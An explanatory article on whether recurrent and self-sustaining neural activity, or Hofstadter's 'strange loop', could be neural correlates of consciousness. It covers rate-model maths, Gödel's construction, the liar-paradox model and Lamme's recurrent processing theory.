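# Strange loops and self-sustaining recurrent neural activity as candidate neural correlates of consciousness

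## Three meanings of "loop" and what a neural correlate is

A neural correlate of consciousness is the smallest set of brain mechanisms that are together sufficient for a particular conscious experience, such as seeing a face. Several theories in neuroscience propose loops as candidates, holding that a perception becomes conscious when neural signals travel back and forth and keep activity going. By contrast, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposes that a self, the thing a person calls "I", is a "strange loop" of symbols that come to represent themselves. Because both ideas use the word "loop", it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for the other.

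### Wiring, activity and reference

At least three things go by the name of loop in this literature:

- A wiring loop is a closed path of connections along which a neuron's output can return to it. The smallest possible case is a single neuron with a synapse (a connection between neurons) onto itself, which *The autapse* takes as the simplest model of a short-term memory circuit.
- Self-sustaining activity is activity that a circuit keeps up through its own connections after the input has stopped.
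- A self-referring representation is a pattern that stands for the system containing it. Hofstadter's strange loop belongs here, with further conditions attached.

A circuit can have many wiring loops and no self-sustaining activity. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is an example. It is the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes, which reach it through a relay deep in the brain called the thalamus, and its neurons excite one another heavily. When experimenters silenced the thalamic input in mice, V1 activity decayed with a time constant of roughly 10 milliseconds (ms), meaning that it fell to about 37% of its starting value in that time. A single neuron's activity fades about as fast. *Stabilized Supralinear Network Model of Responses to Surround Stimuli* reproduces this result in a simulated V1 with strong local excitation. With the input cut, the excitatory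 cells' activity decayed with time constants between 9.75 and 10.04 ms, depending on the stimulus. Each excitatory cell in the model had a time constant of 10 ms on its own, so the loops had almost no effect on how long activity lasted. This is because inhibitory neurons balance the excitation closely enough that no pattern of activity can keep re-exciting itself.

Silencing the thalamus in the mouse experiment also breaks the larger loop between thalamus and cortex, so the result shows only that V1 does not sustain activity alone. The larger loop may matter. Under normal conditions, activity in primate cortex stays correlated with itself for about 65 ms in primary sensory areas and 200–350 ms in motor and frontal areas, and the same paper names the thalamus-cortex loop as one possible source of these longer times.

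Self-sustaining activity needs no representation of a self. *Bursting Reverberation as a Multiscale Neuronal Network Process Driven by Synaptic Depression-Facilitation* describes islands of 5 to 30 hippocampal neurons grown in a dish, and there is no reason to think that anything in such an island represents the island. Yet one electrical impulse in any neuron could start a burst of activity lasting 1 to 4 seconds. A second impulse 5 seconds later set off a much shorter burst, while one more than 35 seconds later set off a burst of normal length.

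*Memory without feedback in a neural network* shows in a model that activity can also outlast its input without a wiring loop, by passing along a chain of neurons. Something can refer to the system that contains it without any activity, as a map on a library wall does when it includes the library.

### Feedforward, feedback and lateral connections

Neuroscientists rank brain areas in a rough hierarchy, with the areas closest to the senses at the bottom. Feedforward connections run from lower areas to higher ones, feedback connections run from higher to lower, and lateral connections link neurons within one area. In the mouse, V1 receives feedforward connections from the thalamus and feedback connections from a higher visual area, LM. The terms can also describe connections between layers of one area. *Characteristics and dynamical signatures of recurrent cortical circuits during context-dependent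 processing* models layer 2/3 of V1 and counts excitation from layer 4 of V1 as feedforward.

Feedback does not necessarily amplify activity. In the model from *Cell type-specific connectome predicts distributed working memory activity in the mouse brain*, feedforward connections between thalamus and cortex are slightly biased towards excitatory neurons, and feedback connections are biased towards inhibitory ones.

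The feedforward sweep is the first pass of signals up through successive brain areas after a stimulus, before any feedback arrives. Recurrent processing is signalling through feedback or lateral connections. It can occur without self-sustaining activity, as when a signal goes up to a higher area, comes back down once, changes the lower area's response and fades. Theories of consciousness differ over whether they require recurrent processing or self-sustaining activity.

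### How a loop can hold activity

In the 1930s, before anyone had recorded activity circulating in the brain, the Spanish neuroscientist Rafael Lorente de Nó described closed chains of neurons, which became known as reverberating circuits. He proposed that impulses could travel round them and re-excite the cells where they began. The psychologist Donald Hebb built a theory of memory on these circuits in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). In Hebb's account, neurons that repeatedly take part in firing one another strengthen their connections and form a "cell assembly", a group that can keep firing after the stimulus has gone. This reverberation holds the memory briefly and causes the lasting changes that preserve it.

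Later recordings gave the idea some support. *Persistent Activity in the Brain* (Funahashi and Procyk, 2022) recounts how Fuster and Alexander first found neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, that kept firing while an animal waited to respond to an earlier cue. *Biphasic Cholinergic Modulation of Reverberatory Activity in Neuronal Networks* reports activity with the characteristics of Hebb's reverberation in small networks of cultured neurons, where the mechanism is far easier to study than in a whole brain.

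A single equation is enough to show when a wiring loop sustains activity and when it does not. Take a population of neurons that excite one another, and let r be its average firing rate. Without any drive, r decays with time constant τ. The population's own output, which returns to it with strength w, pushes r up, and so does outside input I:

τ dr/dt = −r + wr + I

Fee, in *Recurrent Networks*, a lecture at MIT, solves the same equation in different letters. Collecting the terms in r gives

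τ dr/dt = −(1 − w)r + I

The rate stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, so the steady state is r = I/(1 − w). For w below 1, dividing the whole equation by (1 − w) gives

[τ/(1 − w)] dr/dt = −r + I/(1 − w)

This has the same form as the equation for a population with no feedback, except that τ/(1 − w) has replaced τ and I/(1 − w) has replaced I. Positive feedback therefore makes the response larger and slower by the same factor. With τ = 10 ms:

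| Feedback strength w | Steady state | Effective time constant |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (the population inhibits itself) | I/2 | 5 ms |
| 0 (no feedback) | I | 10 ms |
| 0.5 | 2I | 20 ms |
| 0.9 | 10I | 100 ms |
| 0.99 | 100I | 1 s |

In every case in this table, activity returns to zero after the input stops. At w = 0.99 it does so slowly, and about 61% of the activity remains half a second after the input ends. An experimenter who stopped recording then could easily mistake this slow decay for self-sustaining activity.

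Fee shows that the equation also applies to a larger network with symmetric connections, which behaves like a set of independent populations. Each population corresponds to a certain pattern of activity and has its own value of w. Two neurons that excite each other with strength 0.8 have two such patterns. When both rise together, w is 0.8, and the loop multiplies the input by 5 and prolongs the activity. When one rises as the other falls, w is −0.8, and the loop reduces the input to a little over half its size and shortens the activity.

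When w is exactly 1, feedback cancels decay, so the circuit adds up its input and holds the total. It could serve as a memory, but only if feedback matches decay almost exactly. *An oscillatory mechanism for multi-level storage in short-term memory* (Champion, Gozel and colleagues, 2023) shows that changing the feedback by 5% in either direction makes activity decay or grow uncontrollably. In the equation above, w = 0.95 gives decay with a time constant of only 200 ms.

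Above w = 1 the equation predicts growth without limit, which no neuron can manage, because firing rates saturate. To allow for this, put the total drive through a response curve F that is shallow for weak drive, steep in the middle and flat at the top:

τ dr/dt = −r + F(wr + I)

The effective strength of the feedback is now w times the slope of F, and it changes with the firing rate. The circuit cancels small disturbances where this strength is below 1 and amplifies them where it is above 1.

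In *Neural Rate Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues work through a case with w = 5 and a weak, steady background input of 0.5. The rate, which has a maximum near 1, can stay constant at 0.042, 0.447 or 0.900. The effective feedback at these values is about 0.42, 1.50 and 0.37 respectively. The circuit is therefore stable at 0.042 and 0.900, but at 0.447 any slight disturbance moves it toward one of the other two values. A system with two stable states is called bistable.

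Suppose the circuit is resting at 0.042 and a brief pulse of extra input lifts the rate to 0.3. Feedback at that rate is too weak to make up for decay, so the rate falls back to 0.042. If a stronger pulse lifts the rate to 0.5, feedback exceeds decay, and the rate climbs until saturation stops it at 0.900, where it stays after the pulse ends. Switching the circuit off requires pushing the rate below 0.447. Random fluctuations in the input can also switch the circuit on or off.

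In this example, the high state at w = 5 exists only with the steady background input. Raising w to 6 restores the high state without any input. The circuit then has stable rates of 0 and about 0.93, and its activity in the high state meets the strict definition of self-sustaining.

A stable resting rate of this sort is the simplest kind of attractor. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define an attractor as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. An experimenter can therefore test for one by disturbing the circuit slightly and checking whether it returns to its earlier state. Khona and Fiete also point out that inhibition can produce positive feedback, since a neuron that inhibits its own inhibitor reinforces its own activity.

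It is less certain how far real cortex works like this switch. Champion and colleagues note that the high state in simple models is usually much higher than the firing rates recorded during memory tasks. It also stores only "on" or "off". Their remedy is a rhythmic input, which gives their model several stable rates and lets it tolerate 5% errors in the feedback. It is also uncertain where the loop is. *Mechanisms of distributed working memory in a large-scale network of macaque neocortex* presents a model in which an isolated area can sustain activity only if its local coupling exceeds 0.4655. The modellers kept every area below that value, so any lasting activity had to come from connections between areas. They chose this partly because no experiment has conclusively shown an isolated cortical area sustaining memory activity.

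### What counts as a neural correlate

Connecting self-sustaining activity in a circuit to consciousness requires a standard of evidence. Most researchers take theirs from a programme that Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990. A neural correlate of consciousness is now usually defined as the minimal set of neural mechanisms jointly sufficient for a particular conscious experience. "Sufficient" means that when the mechanisms are active, the experience occurs. "Minimal" rules out the whole brain, which is sufficient but uninformative. *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle* disputes this standard and argues for a different way of looking at mechanisms.

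The definition can apply to the contents of consciousness or to its level. The contents are specific experiences, such as the taste of pineapple. The level is a person's overall state, such as being awake or under anaesthesia. *It is time to combine the two main traditions in the research* describes a line of research on each. Research on level compares conscious people with unconscious ones, while research on contents compares what conscious people do and do not perceive. A loop could matter for one and not the other. For instance, if some recurrent activity stops under anaesthesia, it may be necessary for any experience at all without determining whether the person sees a face or a house.

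The standard method for contents is to show people the same stimulus many times under conditions where they notice it only some of the time, ask on each trial whether they saw it, and compare brain activity between seen and unseen trials. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from electrodes inside the human skull, explains why the stimulus should not change. Many older experiments hid the stimulus with a second image, the mask, and made it visible by changing the mask's timing, so some of the difference in brain activity could have come from the timing. Newer experiments tend to use one faint stimulus, at the edge of visibility, throughout.

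Even a perfectly matched comparison picks up differences other than the experience itself. Suppose that seeing a faint flash depended on pushing the switch described above past its tipping point. Whether the flash succeeded would depend partly on the circuit's activity just beforehand, which might vary with attention or alertness. On seen trials the person would also remember the flash and press a button. Comparing seen and unseen trials would show all of these differences, though attention would be a precondition of the experience and the memory and button press would be consequences of it.

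*Using multivariate decoding to go beyond contrastive analyses in consciousness research* describes an experiment that used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, to separate neural correlates of consciousness from its preconditions and consequences. A signal around 100 ms after the stimulus differed between seen and unseen trials only when people had no expectation of what would appear, which suggests a precondition. A later wave called the P300 differed only when people had to store the stimulus in working memory, which suggests a consequence. The difference at around 200–300 ms appeared in all conditions, so it was the most likely correlate of the three. The paper points out a weakness in the method, which is that it assumes quite different manipulations can produce the same experience.

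No-report designs tackle the consequences by inferring what people perceive without asking them to respond. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* describes several ways of doing it:

- Stimuli appear at the edge of the screen while people work on a task in the centre and fail to notice them. The experimenter then tells them about the stimuli and repeats the display, sometimes with the stimuli still irrelevant to the task.
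- People watch passively, and involuntary eye movements indicate what they are seeing.
- The experimenter varies the strength of the stimulus and assumes that people see the strong ones. This changes the stimulus as well as the experience, so the results need comparing with a version in which people do report.

These designs remove the button press and the planning for it, but people can still privately notice that they saw something and remember it. This is a particular problem for theories about self-sustaining activity, because such activity is also a leading explanation of short-term memory. If a circuit keeps firing for a second after a seen stimulus but not after an unseen one, the firing could reflect either the experience or the memory of it.

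No-report designs also carry the opposite risk, of ruling out activity that is part of the neural correlate. When a difference between seen and unseen trials disappears in such a design, researchers usually attribute it to reporting. But scalp EEG and brain scanners can miss brief activity or activity in small groups of neurons. In no-report experiments on animals, electrodes inside the brain have found prefrontal activity that these non-invasive methods did not readily show.

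## Hofstadter's strange loop and what it says about the brain

Hofstadter first set out his theory of the self in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a Pulitzer Prize-winning book about mathematics, art and music. He felt that readers had largely missed its thesis about consciousness, and he restated it in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). Both books describe the brain mostly at a high level, and their argument relies less on individual neurons than the word "loop" might suggest.

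### From symbols to a self

Hofstadter uses "symbol" to mean a structure in the brain that becomes active whenever a person perceives or thinks about a particular thing or category. Someone who knows of the Eiffel Tower has a symbol for it, and people also have symbols for actions such as kicking and relations such as "between". Hofstadter does not commit to a physical form for symbols. Nenu (2022), in *Douglas Hofstadter's Gödelian Philosophy of Mind*, takes them to be bundles of neurons that fire together in specific patterns. On this reading, symbols overlap, lack sharp boundaries and can be more or less active.

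In Hofstadter's account, perception reduces a vast number of incoming signals to a few active symbols. In one of his examples, a traveller in an airport receives countless chemical signals through the nose and ends up with the symbols "sweet" and "smell", or perhaps "Cinnabon" and "nearby". Signals carrying expectations also travel outward from the symbols, and a perception settles when the two streams converge on an interpretation. This two-way flow comes close to what neuroscientists call recurrent processing, but Hofstadter mentions it as a complication in how perception works and introduces the strange loop only later.

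An animal that sorts its surroundings into categories will probably form a crude category for itself, because it is always present. How far this self-representation develops depends on the animal's stock of symbols. Hofstadter doubts that a mosquito has any, and would compare its inner life to a thermostat's. Humans can combine old symbols into new ones without limit, which lets them represent practically anything, including the activity of their own symbols.

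A newborn has at most the seed of a self-symbol. It grows because people act, see what happens and add the result to their picture of themselves. A child kicks a ball and it flies off. Other people laugh or get angry, address the child as "you", and let her know that she is funny or bad at public speaking. Eventually the self-symbol becomes the most complex symbol in the brain.

Hofstadter does not think this cycle of acting and learning is enough, because a strange loop also requires a paradox. He argues that the paradox arises because people can think, using a rich stock of symbols, but cannot perceive anything in their brains below the level of those symbols, such as a neuron firing. They notice that they wanted a drink and then their arm moved, so they conclude that "I" moved it. In Hofstadter's view, physical causes run upward, from particles to neurons to symbols, but the self-symbol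 seems to act downward on the neurons. This apparent downward causation makes the loop strange.

Hofstadter's short definition of a strange loop is a "paradoxical level-crossing feedback loop". Each step seems to lead up a level in some hierarchy, yet the steps end where they began. The usual illustration is M. C. Escher's lithograph *Drawing Hands*, in which two hands draw each other. An artist is a level above the drawing, so each hand is a level above the other. The paradox disappears once one remembers that Escher drew both hands. Hofstadter calls Escher's level "inviolate" because nothing in the picture can affect it. Nenu concludes that the self is an illusory loop of this kind, with neurons at the inviolate level.

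### What the Gödel sentence contributes

Hofstadter takes his example of a strange loop that is not an illusion from the work of the logician Kurt Gödel. In *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell built a formal system (PM) that derives mathematical statements from axioms by fixed rules. Russell designed it so that no statement could refer to itself. Gödel got around this restriction by giving every formula a code number. Statements about formulas then become statements about numbers, which PM can express. For example, "formula number n is provable in PM" becomes an arithmetical property of n.

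A formula can hardly contain its own code number written out in full, because the number would be too long to fit. It can contain a description of that number, however, and Gödel's construction supplies one:

1. Some formulas have a gap where a number can go. Let d(n) be the code number of the formula that results from writing n in the gap of formula number n.
2. Let A(x) be the formula "formula number d(x) is not provable", where x marks the gap, and let a be the code number of A(x).
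3. Write a in the gap. The result, A(a), states that formula number d(a) is not provable. But d(a) is the code number of A(a).

So A(a), usually known as G, states that G is not provable. If PM could prove G, it could also prove that G is provable, since checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic, and PM would contradict itself. If PM is consistent, then, it cannot prove G, and G is true. The general form of the construction is the diagonal lemma. For any property φ that the system can express, there is a sentence ψ for which the system proves

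ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝)

where ⌜ψ⌝ is the code number of ψ. Putting "is not provable" for φ gives G.

One idea Hofstadter takes from this is that self-reference turned up in PM against its designers' wishes, simply because PM could express enough arithmetic. He suggests that a brain able to represent the world in enough detail will likewise end up representing itself.

The other idea is that G can be read both as a very long statement about whole numbers and as a short statement about its own provability. Someone who knew only the first reading could search forever for a proof without learning why none appeared, but the second reading explains the failure. Hofstadter says that the meaning of G therefore has a "downward" causal power over what PM can prove, and that "I" can explain events in a brain in the same way.

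Hofstadter makes a similar case with an imaginary computer built of dominoes that tests whether 641 is prime. A complete record of the collisions would account for why one domino is left standing at the end, but the explanation that gives insight is that 641 is prime. Physics World's *Going loopy over consciousness*, a review of his 2007 book, accepts this argument but criticizes him for later abandoning it by conceding that physical law alone determines what matter does.

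### Why neural feedback is not a strange loop

Pointing a camera at the screen that displays its picture creates a simple feedback loop. Scientific American's *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind* describes trying this with a webcam. The screen showed a corridor of screens within screens, which twisted into a spiral when the reviewer turned the camera. A glint of sunlight got caught in the swirl and slowly became something like a planet with red continents. In Hofstadter's more elaborate versions of the experiment, a pattern typically formed within 20 or 30 cycles. It persists because each pass round the loop recreates it, an effect he calls "locking-in".

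A video feedback pattern sustains itself much as a bistable circuit does in its high state, but Hofstadter denies that video feedback is a strange loop. The camera and screen never formed a strict hierarchy that the loop could violate, and the endless regress it suggests is never complete. The system also has no symbols, so nothing in it stands for anything. By Hofstadter's standard, then, a pattern can sustain itself through feedback without forming a strange loop or a self.

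Hofstadter had applied the same standard to neurons in 1979. On page 691 of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in a passage that Nenu quotes, he describes a tangle of neurons that supports a tangle of symbols, much as hardware supports software. He writes that "only the symbol tangle is a Tangled Hierarchy", his other name for a strange loop, and that the tangle of neurons is merely a "simple" one.

If neuron A excites neuron B and B excites A, they form a loop that stays on one level, because each cell has the same kind of effect on the other. A symbol that represents the activity of other symbols is, in one sense, a level above them. If it also represents its own activity, the levels become tangled.

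Finding feedback in the brain therefore does not establish that the brain contains a strange loop. The reverberating islands of cultured neurons do not contain one, and neither does a mouse's visual cortex merely because a higher area sends signals back to it. Hofstadter would expect perception to fail if feedback were blocked, since on his account expectations have to flow outward for a perception to settle. But someone who thought that feedback only helps to clean up a noisy image would expect the same result. Evidence for a strange loop would have to show activity that represents the person, tracks what the person's other representations are doing, and affects them in turn. Neither a wiring diagram nor a measurement of how long neurons keep firing can establish this.

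The theory is also hard to test because it does not predict which connections matter. Landsman (2007), in a review also titled *I Am a Strange Loop*, reports Hofstadter's view that the brain's physical structure is as irrelevant to explaining consciousness as the chemistry of air molecules is to the sensation of music. Landsman adds that the book cites no serious laboratory experiments. If an experiment showed that some feedback pathway was unnecessary for consciousness, Hofstadter could reply that the symbols use another pathway.

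Some later work uses the term more loosely. Prokopenko, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Biological arrow of time*, apply "tangled hierarchy" to loops of causation between higher and lower levels of living systems, such as those in ant foraging. They distinguish tangled hierarchies that model themselves from those that do not. Finding the second kind in a brain would not support Hofstadter's account of the self.

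### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that Hofstadter does not explain how to get a self-symbol out of a network of neurons. Gödel built up to his sentence through 46 stages of definitions, which a logician can follow for other systems. Nenu points out that Hofstadter gives no such instructions and simply assumes that the self-symbol exists. Nobody knows how neurons make up even an ordinary symbol, such as the one for "dog". Nenu finds it plausible that a brain complex enough to mirror the world will come to mirror its own mirroring, but thinks researchers have no practical way to confirm or refute this.

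Hofstadter can reply that he is offering an analogy. He warned in 1979 that it would be a mistake to expect results from mathematical logic to hold unchanged in another field. As Nenu concedes, a philosopher interested in what "I" means may not need the engineering details. But Hofstadter also wrote that anyone guided by Gödel's proof must carry the analogy through thoroughly, which is impossible without those details. He and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell did implement part of his account of symbols in a program called Copycat. It solves analogy puzzles with letters, using concepts that become more or less active as it works, but it has no self-symbol.

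Nenu's second criticism is that minds have no counterpart to the diagonal lemma. The lemma guarantees a self-referring sentence for any property that the system can express, and it can do so because formulas are exact objects. Symbols in a brain are vague and overlapping, so no theorem guarantees that a self-symbol will emerge from them. There are other mismatches:

- A formal system has infinitely many sentences like G, and none is special, whereas a brain has one dominant self-symbol.
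- G never changes, while a self changes constantly and eventually dies.
- Nothing happens in arithmetic, so G cannot cause anything in the sense in which a decision causes an arm to move.

Hofstadter uses the domino example to address causation. He sees little difference between a cause and an abstract reason that explains a large pattern, and Nenu has some sympathy with this view.

Such reasons may not need Gödel's self-reference. Nenu makes the same point with a chess position in which a white bishop stands outside its own pawns. The pawns that would have had to move to let it out are still on their starting squares, and all eight white pawns remain on the board, so none can have been promoted to a bishop. Legal play therefore cannot reach the position. A person can see this without searching through sequences of moves, and the position does not refer to itself.

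Hofstadter's claim that one can tell whether a sentence like G is provable merely from knowing what it means also faces a technical problem. Logicians call a sentence that states that it *is* provable a Henkin sentence. If Hofstadter were right, every Henkin sentence should be provable. Nenu cites results by the logicians Albert Visser and Lavinia Picollo showing that this depends on how "provable" is expressed in arithmetic. With one way of expressing it, the Henkin sentence is provable, with another the system can neither prove nor refute the sentence, and with a third the system refutes it.

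Hofstadter could limit his claim to versions of "provable" that meet three standard requirements, the Löb conditions, which guarantee that the Henkin sentence is provable. But checking those conditions requires knowing how the formula is constructed, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a self-symbol.

Landsman doubts that the loop in the brain closes the way Gödel's does. The high-level reading in Gödel's proof refers back to the underlying formal system, but the symbols in Hofstadter's account of the brain refer to other symbols and never to neurons. Landsman remarks that scientific papers about neurons do use symbols to refer to neurons, and they neither explain consciousness nor produce it.

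Hofstadter already accepts much of this. One of the two ingredients in his theory is people's inability to perceive their neurons, and in 1979 he described the neural level as inviolate. But if the mental loop stays among the symbols while Gödel's loop returns to the bottom level, Gödel's sentence G is a weaker model for the self than Hofstadter suggests.

Other critics doubt that a theory of the self explains experience. According to Nenu, the philosopher David Chalmers, once Hofstadter's doctoral student, objects that the analysis concerns introspection and free will more than subjective experience. Hofstadter replies that the belief that something remains to be explained is left over from Descartes, and will disappear for anyone who properly understands his own theory. He treats "thinking", "consciousness" and "having a soul" as synonyms. Nenu expects few people to find this convincing,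 and Hofstadter does seem to be rejecting the question more than answering it.

In *What Am I?*, her review for Nature, Blackmore (2007) writes that a strange loop makes sense of moments of self-awareness, but that the theory seems to imply that people are not conscious most of the time, when they are not thinking about themselves. She thinks this may be right, but Hofstadter does not discuss it. She also raises moments of stillness or complete absorption, which people describe as clearer than ordinary consciousness even though their sense of self has faded. *Going loopy over consciousness* similarly argues that most conscious thought is not about the thinker, and that Gödel's sentences are about themselves but are not conscious.

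Hofstadter has a partial defence in a 1979 passage, which describes the self-symbol as a subsystem that constantly keeps track of which other symbols are active. It could do this in the background while a person is absorbed in music and not thinking about themselves. But the defence implies that if the subsystem's activity fell during absorption, experience should fade too, and the reports that Blackmore describes suggest the opposite.

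In experiments on neural correlates, a person has a self-symbol on both seen and unseen trials, so its presence cannot explain the difference between them. Hofstadter would need to say that the stimulus activates a symbol on both kinds of trial but that the self-symbol registers it only on seen trials. He does not develop this claim about perception.

### The liar sentence in brains and computers

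Fraser, Solé and De las Cuevas (2021), in *Why Can the Brain (and Not a Computer) Make Sense of the Liar Paradox?*, tried to turn Hofstadter's idea into a formal model. They begin with the liar sentence, "This sentence is false," which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Thinking that a sentence is true must involve a different brain state from thinking that it is false, and a brain can be in only one state at a time. They ask how people can still understand the contradiction.

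The Strange Loop Model divides the relevant parts of the brain into two modules. A consciousness module determines what the person is aware of at each moment. A cognition module takes that as input, applies a rule of inference and sends back the conclusion, which becomes the next thing the person is aware of. The cognition module labels every sentence with a time, so it can hold "true at step 0" and "false at step 1" as separate entries without conflict.

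For the liar sentence, the process runs as follows. At step 0 the person supposes that the sentence is true. The cognition module infers that what it states must hold, so at step 1 the person thinks that it is false. But that is exactly what the sentence states, so at step 2 the person thinks that it is true again. Writing s for the truth value, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the paradox is that

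s = 1 − s

has no solution among 0 and 1. The version with time,

s(t + 1) = 1 − s(t)

gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and no single step contains a contradiction. The person recognises the paradox by remembering both conclusions. The paper works through a longer paradox about truth in twelve steps, reaching the two incompatible conclusions at steps 9 and 10 and joining them at step 11. It argues that people do not go round for ever because a repeated thought gets less attention each time, until something else takes over.

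This is a reasonable account of how a physical system can represent a contradiction without being in a contradictory state. But Fraser and colleagues also claim that ordinary computers cannot do the same, and here the argument fails. The program

`while True: s = 1 - s`

produces the same alternation. So does an idealised inverter, an electronic component that turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, when its output feeds its own input after a short delay. A real inverter wired this way may settle at an in-between voltage, so engineers connect three or some larger odd number in a ring. Such ring oscillators are standard circuits.

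According to the paper, a computer faced with the liar sentence gets caught in an endless loop. The program above does, but a slightly longer one can store its earlier states, detect after two steps that it has returned to the first, and report that no consistent value exists. Proof-checking software such as Lean can verify in a few lines that no statement is equivalent to its own negation. Neither a computer nor a person can give a correct verdict of "true" or "false" on the liar sentence. The paper compares a computer that has to decide the sentence's truth value with a brain that only has to notice the contradiction.

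It also describes Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, as feedforward, but a Turing machine can read what it earlier wrote on its tape, so its output does return as input. The paper itself notes that a device could represent contradictions in this way if it had a register for its current conclusion and a second part that updated the register; an ordinary processor has both.

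The paper also holds that only inputs and outputs matter in a computer, whereas the internal pattern of cause and effect is crucial in a brain. This is a premise about what consciousness requires, drawn from integrated information theory. It does not depend on the liar sentence, and the sentence's alternating truth value is not evidence for it.

The model also differs from Hofstadter's account of the self. The liar sentence refers to itself, not to the person thinking about it. A pair of sentences, "The next sentence is false" and "The previous sentence is true", produces a similar alternation although neither refers directly to itself. The model needs two modules that influence each other, but no self-symbol. A recording of two brain areas exchanging alternating signals while someone puzzled over the liar sentence would fit the model, but it would not show whether either area represented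 the person.

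## Theories that tie conscious perception to recurrent activity

Hofstadter's theory begins with the self and doesn't specify which neural connections matter. Theories of conscious perception start from simpler questions, such as how brain activity differs when a person notices a dot on a screen and when they miss it. Recurrent processing theory is the most direct of those that give loops a central role. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme based it on recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys.

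### Lamme's four stages

Lamme divides the brain's response to a visual stimulus into four stages. Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, bring together statements by proponents of five theories, and there Lamme gives roughly this sequence:

1. Shallow feedforward sweep: for about the first 100 ms, signals pass up through the visual areas, where neurons extract features such as orientation, motion and colour.
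2. Deep feedforward sweep: by about 200 ms, the sweep may reach frontal areas that prepare movements.
3. Local recurrence: around the same time, higher visual areas start sending signals back to lower ones, and the exchange repeats.
4. Widespread recurrence: the exchange spreads to frontal areas, and the person can remember the stimulus and report it.

How far the signals travel depends on attention, and only those from attended stimuli reach frontal cortex. For Lamme, whether a person has an experience depends only on whether the signals return. A deep feedforward sweep can therefore influence behavior without producing an experience. Local recurrence can produce an experience that the person cannot report. Lamme calls local recurrence "seeing" and widespread recurrence "knowing".

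Lamme (2020), in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, describes the recordings behind this distinction. Monkeys looked at a square made of short parallel lines on a background of lines with a different orientation. Neurons in V1 at first responded equally to a line whether it belonged to the square or the background, but later fired more if it belonged to the square. A V1 neuron receives signals from only a small part of the image, so it needs information from elsewhere to distinguish figure from background. Lesion experiments confirmed that this information arrives through feedback. Under anaesthesia, or when the monkey missed the square, the early response remained but the later increase disappeared.

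### Why experience might come before report

The feedforward sweep takes about 10 ms at each level and can activate face-selective neurons, or even frontal cortex, when a person sees nothing. Lamme's *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006) used this to argue that activity in frontal cortex cannot be what makes a perception conscious. Neurons at the front of the head fire the same kind of impulse as those at the back, so he concluded that recurrence was what mattered.

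This argument shows that a feedforward sweep into frontal cortex is not enough for experience, but not that local recurrence is enough. When people report seeing something, recurrence is usually widespread, so we cannot tell from these cases whether a smaller loop would have been enough. Cases with only local recurrence would be a better test, but people report nothing in those cases.

Lamme's second argument is that consciousness makes learning possible. Recurrent processing keeps connected neurons active at the same time, and Hebb expected synapses to strengthen under this condition. Lamme infers that stimuli leave a lasting trace only if they evoke recurrence. But a feedforward signal can also strengthen the synapse between two neurons, because it makes one fire just after the other. Lamme also cites people who learn from stimuli they did not attend to, but this supports him only if they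 experienced the stimuli, which is disputed.

Lamme's best argument is that exchanges between higher and lower visual areas could combine the features we see together. A neuron can signal that a face is present, but a person sees the face together with its colour, shape and position. An experiment by Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues fits this idea. It used the Kanizsa illusion, in which discs with wedges cut out of them seem to form the corners of a shape. Brain activity still reflected the illusory shape when people missed it because they were attending to an earlier target, but not when a mask made it invisible. Lamme concludes that the brain combines features whenever a stimulus is visible, whether or not the person attends to it.

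The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, the main proponent of workspace theory, replies that a theory of consciousness only has to explain what separates conscious from unconscious processing, not how the brain organises a visual scene. If the brain can form the Kanizsa shape without the person experiencing it, explaining how it forms the shape does not explain the experience.

Lamme also asks why an illusion persists even when we know it is one, if consciousness involves combining information across the whole brain. This is less of a problem for Dehaene, since frontal areas could receive the results of visual processing without being able to change them.

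### The dispute over experience without access

The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like, from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, reporting and controlling action. In Lamme's theory, local recurrence produces phenomenal consciousness without access.

In one experiment that Lamme relies on, people watched a stream of black and white letters and reported the white vowels. Squares sometimes appeared in the textured background around the letters. Half of the participants said afterwards that they had not noticed any squares, but scalp recordings and brain scans showed recurrent interactions between their visual areas. Lamme suggests that they may have seen the squares and forgotten them.

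In another experiment, researchers made monkeys more reluctant to report a figure by increasing the number of trials without one. Recurrent signals then appeared even on some trials where the monkey failed to report a figure that was there. A monkey can become less willing to report a figure without any change in what it sees, so its failure to report is weak evidence that it did not experience the figure, though this does not show that it did.

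A much older experiment by the psychologist George Sperling raises the same problem. People who glimpsed a grid of letters could name only about four of them. But if a tone just after the grid disappeared indicated which row to report, they could name most of the letters in that row, whichever row it was. According to *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement*, Block concludes that people experience all the letters but can report only a few. Dehaene and colleagues think this richness is an illusion. In their view, people mistakenly believe they were already experiencing every detail because they can turn their attention to any detail.

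Lamme's group found something similar with pairs of pictures that differ in one object. People often miss the change, but they can identify the object if a cue points to it after the first picture disappears and before the second appears. The brain evidently keeps a detailed record of the first picture for a while, but it is harder to tell whether the record was conscious before the cue. Dehaene cites experiments in which a cue made people see a faint stimulus they would otherwise have missed, hundreds of milliseconds after it appeared. The cue in Lamme's experiments may likewise have made the record conscious.

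Workspace theorists classify local recurrence as "preconscious", meaning that the information it carries could become conscious if the person attended to it. In 2006 they doubted that science could establish whether this state involves any experience. Lamme thinks it can, if researchers give neural evidence the same weight as reports. He argues that if an unreported state has the neural feature that makes reported states conscious, researchers should accept that it is conscious too, just as biologists accept that dolphins are mammals although they look like fish.

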